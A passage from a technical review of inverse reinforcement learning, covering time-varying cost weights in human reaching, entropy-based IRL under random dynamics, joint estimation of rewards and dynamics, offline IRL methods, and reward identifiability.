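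Mehrdad and colleagues conclude that a single time-varying cost may govern human reaching. People's costs do seem similar, because replacing 15 personal costs with a shared one made almost no difference. But requiring each person's cost to cover all five starting postures added almost 3° to the error. This suggests that the best weights depend on the starting posture, which should not happen if the cost is truly general. The comparison with fixed weights is also harder to interpret than the one in the 2025 study, because the fitting method changed along with the weights.

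Both studies found that joint acceleration mattered most, especially at the start and end of the movement, and that energy mattered little. Berret and colleagues had found that energy mattered a lot. In the 2026 paper, Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the earlier errors were so large that many mixtures of costs would have fitted equally well. The same doubt applies, though less strongly, to a cost whose predictions are off by 12.5°.

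Both studies assume the dynamics are known. They model the arm as two joints moving in a plane and take its masses from standard tables of body measurements. An error in those masses would distort the torque and energy terms. A cost based only on joint acceleration would be less sensitive to such errors, since it predicts the same movement for a heavy arm as for a light one, provided the muscles are strong enough.

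### Finding where the weights switch

Dividing a movement into equal sections is arbitrary because a person's priorities may not change at evenly spaced times. In *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues assume that the weights are constant within each phase of a movement and estimate when each new phase begins.

Their method uses first-order optimality conditions, like those in the work on human walking. At each moment, the learner collects the equations that these conditions impose on the weights over a window of the next few time steps. With r features and n state variables, it needs r + n − 1 independent equations to determine the weights up to scale. It extends the window until it has that many, solves for the weights, and moves to the next moment. If the window crosses into a new phase, the equations are usually inconsistent, which reveals the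 switch.

In a simulation of a two-jointed arm with three phases of 1,000 time steps each, the method recovered all the weights to within about 0.001. When Jin and colleagues raised the number of candidate features from two to six, the average window the method needed grew from 236 time steps to 506. If a researcher adds enough irrelevant features, a phase will end before the learner has seen enough to recover its weights.

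Jin and colleagues then analysed 15 squats by each of six people. In the active part of a squat, almost all the weight was on joint acceleration. Between squats, about a third of it moved to joint power. The switches in the weights separated the two phases with 90% to 100% accuracy, compared with an average of 82% for an earlier fixed-window method. This is strong evidence that something changes between the phases, but weaker evidence about what the people were minimising, because a method can find the right boundary with the wrong weights, and Jin and colleagues compared a simulated movement with a real one for only one squat. They also needed a model of the body, in this case with ankle, knee and hip joints.

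Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, applied a sliding window to standing long jumps at three distances. Windows work less well when the weights change quickly, because the method treats them as constant within each window. Rickenbach, Arcari and Zeilinger (2023), in *Time Dependent Inverse Optimal Control using Trigonometric Basis Functions*, showed in simulation that the error grows as the weights follow a more curved path. They instead represented each weight as a sum of sines and cosines, which also predicts the weights at times outside the recording. This could be useful for something with a daily rhythm, such as a patient's need for insulin. Their method also requires known dynamics.

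### Changing weights or a missing feature?

*Online Inverse Optimal Control for Time-Varying Cost Weights* (Cao, Luo and Quan, 2024) proves that if the learner has the wrong features, the weights can appear to change even when the person's cost is constant.

Suppose a person's cost is always x⁴, where x is the distance from a target, but the learner's only feature is x². The optimality conditions depend on the slope of the cost, so the learner needs a weight w for which

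w · 2x = 4x³, or w = 2x².

The learner infers a weight of 18 when the person is 3 units from the target and a weight of 2 when the person is 1 unit away. This drop comes only from the learner's choice of feature, although it makes the person appear to care less about the target as they approach it.

A missing cost term could plausibly explain the reaching results instead. None of the seven cost terms measures how accurately the hand arrives, because the model requires it to reach the bar. If people slow down to point accurately, the learner can reproduce this only by adjusting the weights on those seven terms, for example by raising the weight on acceleration at the end. Mehrdad and colleagues connect the rise in this weight with precise stopping. We can't tell from their results whether people change their priorities or always care about something the model leaves out.

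Cao and colleagues also show that when the state weights can vary freely, the data no longer determine both the state weights and the effort weights. They fix the effort weights at 1 to get a unique answer.

### A separate cost for every moment

The most flexible option is to let the cost change at every time step. Englert, Vien and Toussaint (2017), in *Inverse KKT*, write their trajectory cost with a separate set of weights for each time step. Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann (2016), in *Optimal Control and Inverse Optimal Control by Distribution Matching*, fit a different quadratic reward at each step so that the resulting controller reproduces the average and spread of the demonstrations. For an arm with two angles and two velocities, this reward has 14 parameters per time step. The spread is useful because people tend to be most consistent where accuracy matters to them.

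Without further restrictions, however, a cost like this can explain anything. Let x̂_t be the recorded state at time t, and let the cost be

c_t(x) = ‖x − x̂_t‖².

The recorded trajectory has a total cost of zero, and no other trajectory can have a lower one. This is true even if the recording shows a man falling down the stairs, in which case the fall would be interpreted as intended. If we move the target of a reach 10 cm to the right, the old movement still has the lowest cost, because the cost does not depend on the target.

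The reaching studies don't go to this extreme. Their seven terms don't refer to the recorded path, the weights must be positive, and the remaining errors show that the model can't fit every movement. But the 2026 study has seven weights for about every two time steps, and a recording has only four joint angles over two steps, so a single movement has fewer recorded angles than the cost has weights.

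With so many weights, the best test is to predict movements under conditions the learner has not seen. The 2025 study came closest by testing a new person, but only from postures used in training. In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues trained the single cost on a movement by every person from every posture. Neither study tested a new starting posture or a new target location.

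## What goes wrong when the outcomes of actions are random?

Relative entropy IRL and guided cost learning both reweight trajectories, which makes sense only if the demonstrator controls which trajectory occurs. Demonstrators have that control when every action has one possible outcome. But someone who tries to jump over a stream doesn't choose whether they land cleanly or fall in. A method that gives the two outcomes different weights models the person as having some control over which one happens, and it can recover the wrong reward however much data it has.

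### Paying for good luck

With a baseline policy that chooses uniformly and trajectories of equal length, the relative entropy model comes down to

P(τ) ∝ T(τ) e^{R(τ)} = e^{R(τ) + log T(τ)},

where T(τ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory. As Gleave and Toyer point out, the second form implies that a person can get an unlikely outcome by paying a "log cost". A large enough reward will always cover it.

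Suppose a clean jump is worth 5, a soaking is worth −1, and p is 0.5. The model subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, from the value of either outcome, which leaves a clean jump worth 4.31, while the bridge is worth 0. It predicts that the person will jump on 99% of crossings and get wet on only about one jump in 400. But half of all jumps end in the water, so no policy could produce this behaviour. Someone who averages over the two outcomes values a jump at 2 and jumps on 88% of crossings.

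Gleave and Toyer give an example with a more dangerous gamble. An agent can take a slightly longer route that always reaches the goal, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster otherwise. The goal is worth 1 and the disaster −100, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. But the disaster has almost no weight in the formula, because e^{−100} is tiny, and the 50% chance of success subtracts only ln 2 from the log of the lucky trajectory's weight. The model therefore makes the shortcut more likely than the safe route if the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough. If the agent receives the reward once, on arrival, and the shortcut saves one step, this happens when the discount factor γ is below 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. If the goal is worth 10, it happens even at γ = 0.9.

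When the dynamics are deterministic, log T is zero for every possible trajectory, so the problem disappears. Gleave and Toyer therefore assume deterministic dynamics in their account of guided cost learning. They make the same assumption for adversarial IRL. That method can start from a sounder model, but many of its key results hold only in deterministic environments.

The problem remains even if the learner runs the real system. The trial runs contain soakings in the right proportion, but the learner then weights each run by e^{reward}, which changes that proportion. Ziebart's 2008 paper presented the formula only as an approximation, but later work often omits that warning. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the formula to introduce adversarial methods, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives it for random environments.

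### Counting only the randomness of choices

To apply the maximum entropy principle in a random world, we have to decide whose randomness to count. Without discounting, the entropy of a whole trajectory splits into two parts:

Σ_t H(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) + Σ_t H(a_t | s_t)

The first part is the randomness of the world, and the second, called the causal entropy, is the randomness of the person's choices.

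Choosing the policy that maximises the sum favours actions just because their outcomes are uncertain. At the stream with p = 0.5 and no rewards, the trajectory entropy is greatest when the person jumps two-thirds of the time, because the three outcomes are then equally likely. The causal entropy is greatest when the person jumps half the time, as we would expect from someone with no preference. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls the unwanted part "bonus entropy" and notes that it attracts policies to the most random parts of the environment. Including T(τ) in the formula removes this bonus but still lets the person accept a penalty in exchange for good luck.

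*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) solved both problems by maximising only the causal entropy. "Causal" means that an action can depend on what has happened so far but not on what happens later. For example, a person deciding whether to jump doesn't yet know where they will land. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) explains that maximising entropy over whole paths can instead give a distribution that doesn't follow the actual dynamics.

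The resulting policy is π(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) − V(s)}, where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V(s') and V(s) = log Σ_a e^{Q(s,a)}.

This is the noisy choice rule from the start of our stream example, extended to many steps. The future value in Q is an ordinary average over the next states. Without discounting, the trajectory model replaces this average, Σ T V, with log Σ T e^{V}, which gives 4.31 instead of 2 for the jump. The two expressions are equal when an action has only one outcome, so the two models are identical under deterministic dynamics, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states.

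Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the causal model has the smallest worst-case prediction error (log loss) among predictors that match the demonstrator's feature counts and use only the information available at each step. They tested the model on a simulated helicopter with random dynamics, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. The best controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost made the demonstrations optimal. This comparison mostly tests how well the methods tolerate a noisy demonstrator, and both methods had a model of the helicopter.

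Researchers have since extended causal entropy to other settings. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents whose objective is their long-run average reward.

### The wrong reward from unlimited data

We can see how the trajectory model affects the recovered reward by giving relative entropy IRL unlimited data from the stream. The figures below are our own unpublished calculations.

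As before, the true rewards are 5 for a clean jump, −1 for a soaking and 0 for the bridge, and p is 0.5. The person jumps 88% of the time, so the outcomes are 44% clean jumps, 44% soakings and 12% bridge crossings. A baseline policy that chooses uniformly between jumping and the bridge gives 25%, 25% and 50%. If there is one feature for each outcome, the learner has to multiply the baseline's clean jumps and soakings by 1.76 and its bridge crossings by 0.24. The ratio of 1.76 to 0.24 is about e², so the learner assigns both a clean jump and a soaking a reward 2 higher than the bridge's.

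The person and the baseline policy face the same stream, so half of the jumps end in the water in both sets of data. Comparing them therefore can't distinguish the two outcomes, and the learner gives each outcome the value of the jump as a whole. If p then drops to 0.1, a jump is worth −0.4 under the true reward, which predicts that the person will jump 40% of the time. A jump is still worth 2 under the recovered reward, which predicts 88%.

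From these choices alone, even the causal entropy model can recover only the average reward of the two outcomes, which is 2. Rewards of 2 and 2 fit the choices as well as the true rewards of 5 and −1.

Now suppose half of the recorded crossings come from a second place, where the alternative to the bridge is to wade and always get wet. The person wades 27% of the time. The causal model infers from this that a soaking is worth −1, so a clean jump must be worth 5. Relative entropy IRL improves too, but it doesn't reach the right answer:

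| Model and data | Clean jump | Soaking | Predicted jumping at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | −1 | 40% |
| Relative entropy, jumping only | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| Relative entropy, jumping and wading | 0.73 | 0.11 | 54% |
| Causal entropy, jumping and wading | 5 | −1 | 40% |

The improvement at p = 0.1 also comes with a worse prediction at the original stream. With the rewards in the third row, we would predict that the person jumps there only 60% of the time.

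Features shared between outcomes can help as well. If we know that a clean jump is five times as good as a soaking is bad, we can use a single feature with the values 5 and −1. Relative entropy IRL then recovers rewards of 0.61 and −0.12 from the jumping data alone. These have the right signs but are about an eighth of the right size. With these rewards, the predicted chance of jumping at p = 0.1 is 49%.

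This may help explain why Boularias and colleagues got good results on a racetrack and a grid where moves often failed. The racetrack had the same few features in every state, so the learner had to explain many choices with different risks using the same weights. But their graphs measure only how well the resulting policies performed, and a distorted reward can still lead to a good policy.

### Running a policy instead of reweighting luck

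As before, the causal model's gradient is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the predicted ones. To estimate the predicted counts without a formula for T, the learner can use entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximise the current reward plus an entropy bonus. It then runs the policy and counts the features that occur, without reweighting the results, so lucky and unlucky outcomes appear as often as they do in reality.

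Guided cost learning also trains a controller with an entropy bonus, but its importance weights allow that controller to be only roughly right. Without the weights, the controller has to be close to the best one for the current reward, and keeping it there as the reward changes may take a great many interactions with the system.

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) reduce this work by updating the policy and the reward together. Each round improves the policy once, runs it once, compares the run with one demonstration, and changes the reward slightly. The policy changes faster than the reward, so it can keep up.

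After K rounds, the average squared gradient of the likelihood is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the likelihood has a single peak and the algorithm approaches the best weights. If the reward is a neural network, the algorithm may stop at weights that are not the best. The proof also assumes that the learner can evaluate each policy exactly, but in practice it can only approximate the evaluation. Renard and colleagues note that the guarantee also doesn't bound how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the recovered reward.

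Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one demonstration per task. On a four-legged robot, it scored 4,984, compared with 4,572 for the best competing method and 5,926 for the demonstrator. But the standard MuJoCo tasks have deterministic dynamics, so these results provide little evidence of how the method performs when outcomes are random.

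*Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added random noise to the tasks. Its version of adversarial IRL learns a model of the dynamics, then uses the model to average over possible next states and to generate extra practice runs. With 10 demonstrations of a two-legged robot walking, this method scored 2,509, compared with 1,263 for GAIL and 1,170 for ordinary adversarial IRL. The demonstrator scored 3,109. The new method used a million steps in the simulator, while GAIL and ordinary adversarial IRL used 10 million.

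It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from handling random outcomes correctly, because Zhan and colleagues also changed how the policy learns. They found that training it with the learned model was crucial for reducing the number of steps. The scores also don't show that the method recovered the demonstrator's reward. On a noisy version of the one-legged Hopper task, with 100 demonstrations, the learned policy scored 2,821, almost twice the demonstrator's 1,490, so it was not a close imitation.

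Luck can also distort a small set of demonstrations. Suppose 7 of 10 recorded jumps are clean when p is 0.5. A learner that matches feature counts will keep raising the reward for a clean jump and lowering the reward for a soaking to account for the extra clean jumps, unless its weights are limited. A learner that fits only the probability of the person's choices does not use the outcomes of the jumps.

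In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that these two approaches are equivalent with unlimited demonstrations, and with limited ones if the dynamics are deterministic. With limited demonstrations and random outcomes, they differ by a term that measures how lucky the demonstrator was. Fitting the choices avoids this error, but the optimisation problem is nonconvex in general, so a learner may get stuck at a poor solution. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' proof that the likelihood has a single peak, because their proof is for a likelihood averaged over unlimited demonstrations.

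For feature matching with a weighted sum of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measure this error only in directions that affect behaviour under the current dynamics. At the stream with p = 0.5, raising the reward for a clean jump by 3 and lowering that for a soaking by 3 doesn't change the value of jumping, so this change is zero error under their measure. At p = 0.1, the same change would lower the value of a jump by 2.4.

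## Can the dynamics be learned from recorded data alone?

A learner can estimate the dynamics wherever the recordings show what an action led to. Elsewhere it has to make assumptions about the dynamics, and the recovered reward depends on them. Demonstrations make this hard because a competent person rarely takes bad actions, so the recordings seldom show what those actions lead to.

### Estimating the dynamics first

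The simplest approach is to estimate the transition probabilities from the records, then treat them as known while inferring the reward. Economists were doing this about a decade before Russell posed the problem in machine learning. In 1987, John Rust studied how a maintenance manager decided when to replace bus engines. He estimated from the records how quickly the buses accumulated mileage, then looked for costs that would explain the manager's decisions. Hotz and Miller (1993) showed that researchers could often avoid solving the forward problem, because the frequencies of people's choices reveal the differences in value between their options. We used the same idea in the stream example to convert a jumping rate of 88% into a value of 2. Both approaches assume that the decision-makers know the true transition probabilities.

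With good records, the two steps work well. If 66 of 88 jumps are clean, we estimate p as 0.75, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. Since r = (3 − p)/p, this puts r between about 2.6 and 3.5.

The same approach works for linear control if the demonstrator's actions vary. Earlier, we couldn't separate the boat's drift a from its response b because the helmsman always made the same correction for the same error. Suppose that, when the boat is 1 metre off course, the helmsman corrects once by 0.4 and once by 0.6, leaving errors of 0.6 and 0.4 metres. The extra correction of 0.2 reduced the error by 0.2, so b = 1 and therefore a = 1. With an average gain of 0.5, our earlier formula gives q = 0.5. A journey with a fixed end can also provide this variation, because the best gain usually changes as the end approaches.

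Fernandez-Ayala, Deka and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Estimating unknown dynamics and cost as a bilinear system*, extend this kind of calculation to nonlinear systems. They describe the state with extra variables, chosen so that the dynamics become simpler. Suppose a system follows

ẋ = −x + u and ẏ = −y + x²,

where u is the control and a dot means the rate of change. The x² makes the system nonlinear. If we add the variable z = x², we get

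ẏ = −y + z and ż = −2z + 2xu.

The only remaining product is between a state and the control, so the system is bilinear. This way of adding variables comes from Koopman operator theory. The learner estimates the coefficients by regression, then looks for the cost weights that satisfy the optimality conditions. For the type of bilinear system that Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues use, these conditions closely resemble those for linear control with a quadratic cost.

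In our example, one extra variable is enough. Most nonlinear systems would need infinitely many, so the learner uses a finite set and accepts some error. Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues demonstrate the method in simulations and on a robot, but they assume that the recorded trajectories are optimal and cover enough states and controls to identify the weights. Meeting both conditions can be difficult, since people who act optimally have little reason to explore.

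### What competent people don't show

Suppose a rotten log also crosses the stream, and the person steps on it once in 200 crossings. A record of 100 crossings has a 61% chance of not including the log. The person may avoid it because it is likely to break, or because they dislike the slime even though the log would hold their weight. The record is consistent with both explanations, though the first concerns the dynamics and the second the reward.

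If the learner fills the gap by guessing that the log holds half the time, it will have to attribute the rest of the person's avoidance to the reward. The recovered reward will then include a dislike of the log that the person may not have. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) make this objection to the two-step approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. Demonstrations mostly show desirable actions in desirable states, so they often can't support an accurate model of the dynamics. More demonstrations from the same person improve the model only slowly, and a more skilful demonstrator makes the problem worse.

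### Reading the dynamics from choices

The person's choices can supply some of the missing information. Suppose we have already learned that r = 3, and we have a video of the same person at a second stream that shows the take-off but not the landing. The person jumps on 35% of crossings, so the logarithm of the odds is about −0.62. If p is the chance of a clean jump, a jump is worth 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. Setting this equal to −0.62 gives a p of about 0.1.

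Herman and colleagues use this information by fitting the reward and the dynamics together. The probability of the demonstrations is

P(D) = Π_τ P(s₀) Π_t π(a_t|s_t) T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),

where the first product runs over the trajectories and the second over the steps in each one. The policy π depends on the reward and on the dynamics the person believes in, while T describes what really happens. The two-step approach chooses T to fit the observed transitions, then chooses the reward to fit the actions. The joint method chooses both to make the whole product as large as possible. If the person's beliefs are true, the same dynamics appear in π and in T, so every choice affects the estimate.

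To maximize this likelihood by gradient ascent, the learner has to calculate how each transition probability affects the value of each action. At the stream with r = 3, raising p by 0.01 replaces one soaking in a hundred jumps with a clean landing. A clean landing is worth 4 more than a soaking, so the value of a jump rises by 0.04. In a longer task, the change also affects the value of every earlier action that might lead to the jump. The learner calculates these effects by repeatedly passing the changes back through the states, and Herman and colleagues prove that the calculation converges.

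They tested the method on a satellite image divided into squares. A simulated traveller could move in four directions or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time and slipped to each side 10% of the time. In the forest, it succeeded only 30% of the time and otherwise led at random to one of the other possible squares, including the current one. The traveller therefore had to weigh short cuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. The reward put weights of 6 on both the brightness of a square, which favoured roads, and reaching the goal.

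The learner had to estimate two reward weights and 45 transition parameters from demonstrations alone. Herman and colleagues compared joint estimation with causal entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL. Causal entropy IRL used a transition model estimated in advance, and relative entropy IRL used trial runs simulated from such a model. Joint estimation predicted new demonstrations better and needed far fewer demonstrations for training. It also estimated the transitions more accurately, and its predictions remained the best when the researchers transferred the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image. Relative entropy IRL did worse than causal entropy IRL, which the researchers thought was probably because it doesn't handle random outcomes properly.

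The experiment shows that choices can improve an estimate of the dynamics, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated traveller chose according to exactly the model that the learner assumed, and the learner knew that the traveller understood the true dynamics. The learner also knew which squares were forest and that all forest squares behaved alike, so each step in one part of the forest gave information about the rest. If every square had had its own transition probabilities, the learner would have had to estimate many more numbers from the same choices.

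### When reward and dynamics trade off

Joint estimation can't separate the reward from the dynamics if the person's choices are the only evidence about both. As we saw earlier, the same rate of jumping fits either a high chance of success with a modest reward or a low chance with a large one. With enough observed landings, the learner can estimate p, the chance of success, accurately. With only a few, it can make the person's behaviour look sensible by assuming that jumps usually succeed.

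Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, control this trade-off with a number λ, which expresses how accurate we believe the person's model of the world to be. The learner maximises the average over the recorded steps of

log π(a|s) + λ log T̂(s'|s,a),

where T̂ is the person's internal dynamics. A small λ lets T̂ depart from the observed transitions if this helps to explain the actions, while a large λ keeps it close to them.

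Suppose we give the learner at the stream the wrong reward, fixing r at 5 instead of 3. The record again has 88 jumps in 100 crossings, 66 of them clean. The choices alone now imply that p is 0.5, while the landings imply 0.75. The learner estimates p as 0.50 when λ is 0.001, 0.59 when λ is 0.5, and 0.74 when λ is 10. So when λ is small, a wrong reward leads the learner to estimate the dynamics wrongly.

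Wei and colleagues used the same three values of λ on a 5×5 grid with deterministic moves. They gave the learner 100 trajectories of 50 steps each, in which the demonstrator travelled from the lower left corner to the upper right. They expressed the reward as a probability distribution over the squares, with all the probability on the goal.

| Method | Probability on the goal |
|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 |
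| Dynamics first, then reward | 0.36 |
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With λ at 0.5 or 10, about 90% of the probability fell on the goal and the two squares next to it. With λ at 0.001, the joint learner assigned high rewards much further away. Its model also allowed diagonal moves, which were impossible in the real grid, and these tended to point towards the goal. The two-step learner's model also allowed impossible moves, but in random directions. We would expect this pattern if the joint learner had used optimistic dynamics to explain the demonstrator's success.

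The results support fitting the dynamics and the reward together, provided the observed transitions get enough weight. The results don't show how large this weight, λ, should be for a real person. Choosing λ means deciding how well the person understands the world, and a large value would be a mistake if the person has false beliefs.

### Being cautious where the records are thin

In large problems the learner usually represents the dynamics with neural networks, which make predictions even for actions that never appear in the data. A planning algorithm will exploit any overly optimistic prediction. In IRL, such an error also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose a person with r = 3 crosses three times at a wide part of the stream where p is 0.5, walking once and jumping cleanly twice. The learner estimates p as 1 because both jumps succeeded. To explain why the person jumped only two times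 in three, it then sets r to ln 2, about 0.69.

Several methods for offline IRL, meaning IRL from a fixed set of recordings, try to limit this damage. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, first estimate the dynamics with several models. They then assume that the demonstrator maximises the total of

r(s,a) + U(s,a) + entropy of the policy

under the estimated dynamics. U is a penalty that grows where the model is uncertain, which the learner can judge from signs such as disagreement between its models. The learner looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under this cautious policy.

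The penalty makes the planner avoid places where the model may be wrong, but it also changes the inferred reward. At the wide part of the stream, a penalty of 2 on jumping would raise the estimate of r from 0.69 to 2.69, close to the true value of 3. A penalty of 5 would raise it to 5.69. The penalty measures the learner's uncertainty, but the demonstrator may have known the stream for years and might not share it. When the formula treats the demonstrator as equally uncertain, part of the recovered reward depends on how the researcher chose to measure uncertainty.

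Zeng and colleagues prove that the recordings don't have to cover every state and action. To make the problem tractable, they replace the likelihood with a simpler objective. The two differ by at most an amount proportional to the average error in the estimated dynamics over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many recorded transitions. With enough data, the simpler objective gives a reward whose likelihood is nearly the best possible.

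A reward can satisfy this guarantee and still differ from what the person wants. The likelihood is calculated as if the demonstrator planned with the estimated dynamics and the penalty, which the person may not do. The theorem also bounds only a difference in likelihood, and different rewards can have the same likelihood.

*CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds the caution into the reward itself. It learns from expert demonstrations and from recordings of less skilled behaviour, which cover more of the possible states. It repeatedly lowers the reward for behaviour that its current policy produces in the estimated model, and raises the reward for recorded behaviour. The size of the increase depends on how well it can model each recorded step.

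Suppose the model is unreliable for 100 of 1,000 expert steps, and the complete data contain 8,000 steps that the learner can model well. The learner takes all the weight from the 100 unreliable steps and divides it equally among the 8,000 reliable ones, so each gains 1/80 of the weight of an ordinary expert step. As a result, a deliberate action may get no credit because its consequences are hard to predict, while a clumsy but predictable one gets a little. That may be sensible for controlling a robot, but it makes the reward harder to interpret as a description of the person's aims.

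Yue and colleagues tested CLARE on simulated robots, using recordings from the public D4RL collection. The table gives the scores when the learner had 10,000 expert steps and no other data. IQ-Learn is an offline method that doesn't estimate the dynamics. The last column gives results for maximum entropy IRL with a learned model and an existing cautious planner, but without caution in the reward.

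| Robot | Expert | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Copying the actions | Cautious planner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 | 2,445 | 1,666 | 23 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 | 2,854 | 1,436 | 35 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 | 375 | 1,798 | 48 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 | 3,751 | 242 | 0 |

CLARE scored highest on three of the four robots here, and on all four when half of the data came from a mediocre or random controller. With random data on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it scored 2,874, while the next best method scored 257. The near-zero scores in the last column suggest that cautious planning isn't enough if the learner can assign any reward to behaviour that isn't in its data.

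Yue and colleagues also used a learned reward to train a new policy in the real simulator. This worked well, and training was more stable than with the true reward, which they attribute to the caution built into the learned reward. The result is good evidence that the learned reward is useful. It also gives reason to think that the learned reward differs from the expert's, which had no such caution.

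A theorem in the CLARE paper bounds the difference between the expert's average reward per step and the learned policy's. One term in the bound is the average error of the dynamics model multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so an average error of 1% contributes 1.98. Rewards in the theorem lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 2 anyway. The bound correctly implies that model errors matter more in long tasks, but it is too loose to explain why CLARE works as well as it does.

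Wei and colleagues' method needs no separate penalty. When λ is large, T̂ must fit the recordings but is unconstrained elsewhere. The rest of the objective is roughly the reward of the demonstrations minus the expected total reward of the learner's policy in the model. The learner can increase this difference by making T̂ give bad results for actions outside the recordings. It therefore plans against the worst dynamics the data allow.

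Wei and colleagues tested their methods on three of the same robots, using 10 expert trajectories and one of three other sets of recordings that varied in how well they covered the expert's behaviour. Their methods did best in six of the nine combinations of robot and recordings, and came very close to the best in two others. The method of Zeng and colleagues clearly did better in the remaining one, on Half-Cheetah. Wei and colleagues think their approach was too pessimistic there because the recordings covered little of the expert's behaviour. The version of their approach that follows the joint objective more exactly usually scored higher, but its training was less stable.

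Assuming the worst about unseen actions also favours the explanation that a person avoids them because they would turn out badly, not because of a separate dislike. If the learner assumes that the rotten log will break, it can explain why the person avoids the log without inferring that they dislike the slime. This is correct if the log would break, but if it would hold, the learner has missed a real preference, and high scores on robot tasks would not reveal the error.

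### Rewards that fit every possible gap

A learner can report which rewards the recordings support and which they rule out, instead of choosing one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, call a reward feasible if the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible expected total under it. They assume the demonstrator is optimal and always takes the same action in the same state. Earlier work required the policy to be optimal in every state, including those the demonstrator never reached, but recordings can't establish that.

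Even under Lazzati and colleagues' weaker definition, unlimited recordings may not determine the feasible set, because feasibility depends on what the untried actions would have done. They therefore define two sets that the learner can determine, one contained in the true feasible set and one containing it. The smaller set consists of the rewards that are feasible under all the dynamics consistent with the data, and the larger consists of those feasible under at least one of them.

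Suppose someone always takes the bridge, and the true p is 0.1. The bridge is the best choice as long as pr − (1 − p) ≤ 0, so any r up to 9 is feasible. But the record contains no jumps, so as far as we can tell from it, p could be anything from 0 to 1. If jumping always worked (p = 1), r would have to be zero or less, and if it never worked (p = 0), r could be any value. The smaller set is therefore r ≤ 0, and the larger set contains every r.

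Recordings of other people jumping would narrow the range. If they show that p lies between 0.05 and 0.2, every r up to 4 is certainly feasible, every r above 19 is not, and the rewards in between remain undecided. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm, PIRLO, that estimates two sets of rewards in problems with a finite number of states and actions. With high probability, the smaller set (like r up to 4 here) contains only feasible rewards, and the larger set (like r up to 19) contains all of them. They suggest using PIRLO to check rewards that other IRL methods produce, and tried this with recordings of highway driving.

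This certainty may require a lot of data. The bound on the number of trajectories for PIRLO includes a term that grows with the sixth power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 64. A simpler version, which treats the estimated dynamics as exact, avoids this term but can include infeasible rewards in the smaller set. Lazzati and colleagues don't know whether either algorithm needs as much data as its bound specifies.

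Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for the most common kind of data, where every recording comes from the demonstrator. Any reward that is certain to be feasible must then give the demonstrated action at least as much immediate reward as every alternative. Suppose a patient takes a bitter medicine every day. The patient's records can't rule out that refusing it would have led to exactly the same recovery. A reward that explains the patient's choice under all possible dynamics therefore has to make swallowing the medicine at least as pleasant as refusing it. We learn little more from such a reward than that the patient takes the medicine, and Lazzati and colleagues note that this brings IRL close to simple copying.

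This is compatible with the result of Zeng and colleagues, whose data need to cover only the demonstrator's own states and actions. They fill the gaps in the data with one estimated model and a penalty, and guarantee a good fit to the demonstrator's behaviour under those assumptions. Lazzati and colleagues ask which rewards remain correct whatever the gaps contain. If records from other patients show that the outcome is different without the medicine, a reward can make the medicine unpleasant and still be certain to fit.

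## Does a recovered reward still hold when the dynamics change?

The main reason to recover a reward, as in the flooded stream example, is to predict what a person will do after the dynamics change. Economists have worried about such predictions since at least 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules depend on the circumstances they face. A pattern fitted to past decisions can therefore fail when a government changes its policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) applies the same argument to IRL.

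A learner can fail to find the person's own reward even if it has unlimited demonstrations, knows the dynamics exactly and uses the right model of how the person chooses.

### All the rewards that fit

Cao and colleagues assume a noisy chooser, as in causal entropy IRL, who takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) − V(s)}. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

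We can observe π and T, but not r or V. If we put an arbitrary function v in place of V and solve for the reward, we get

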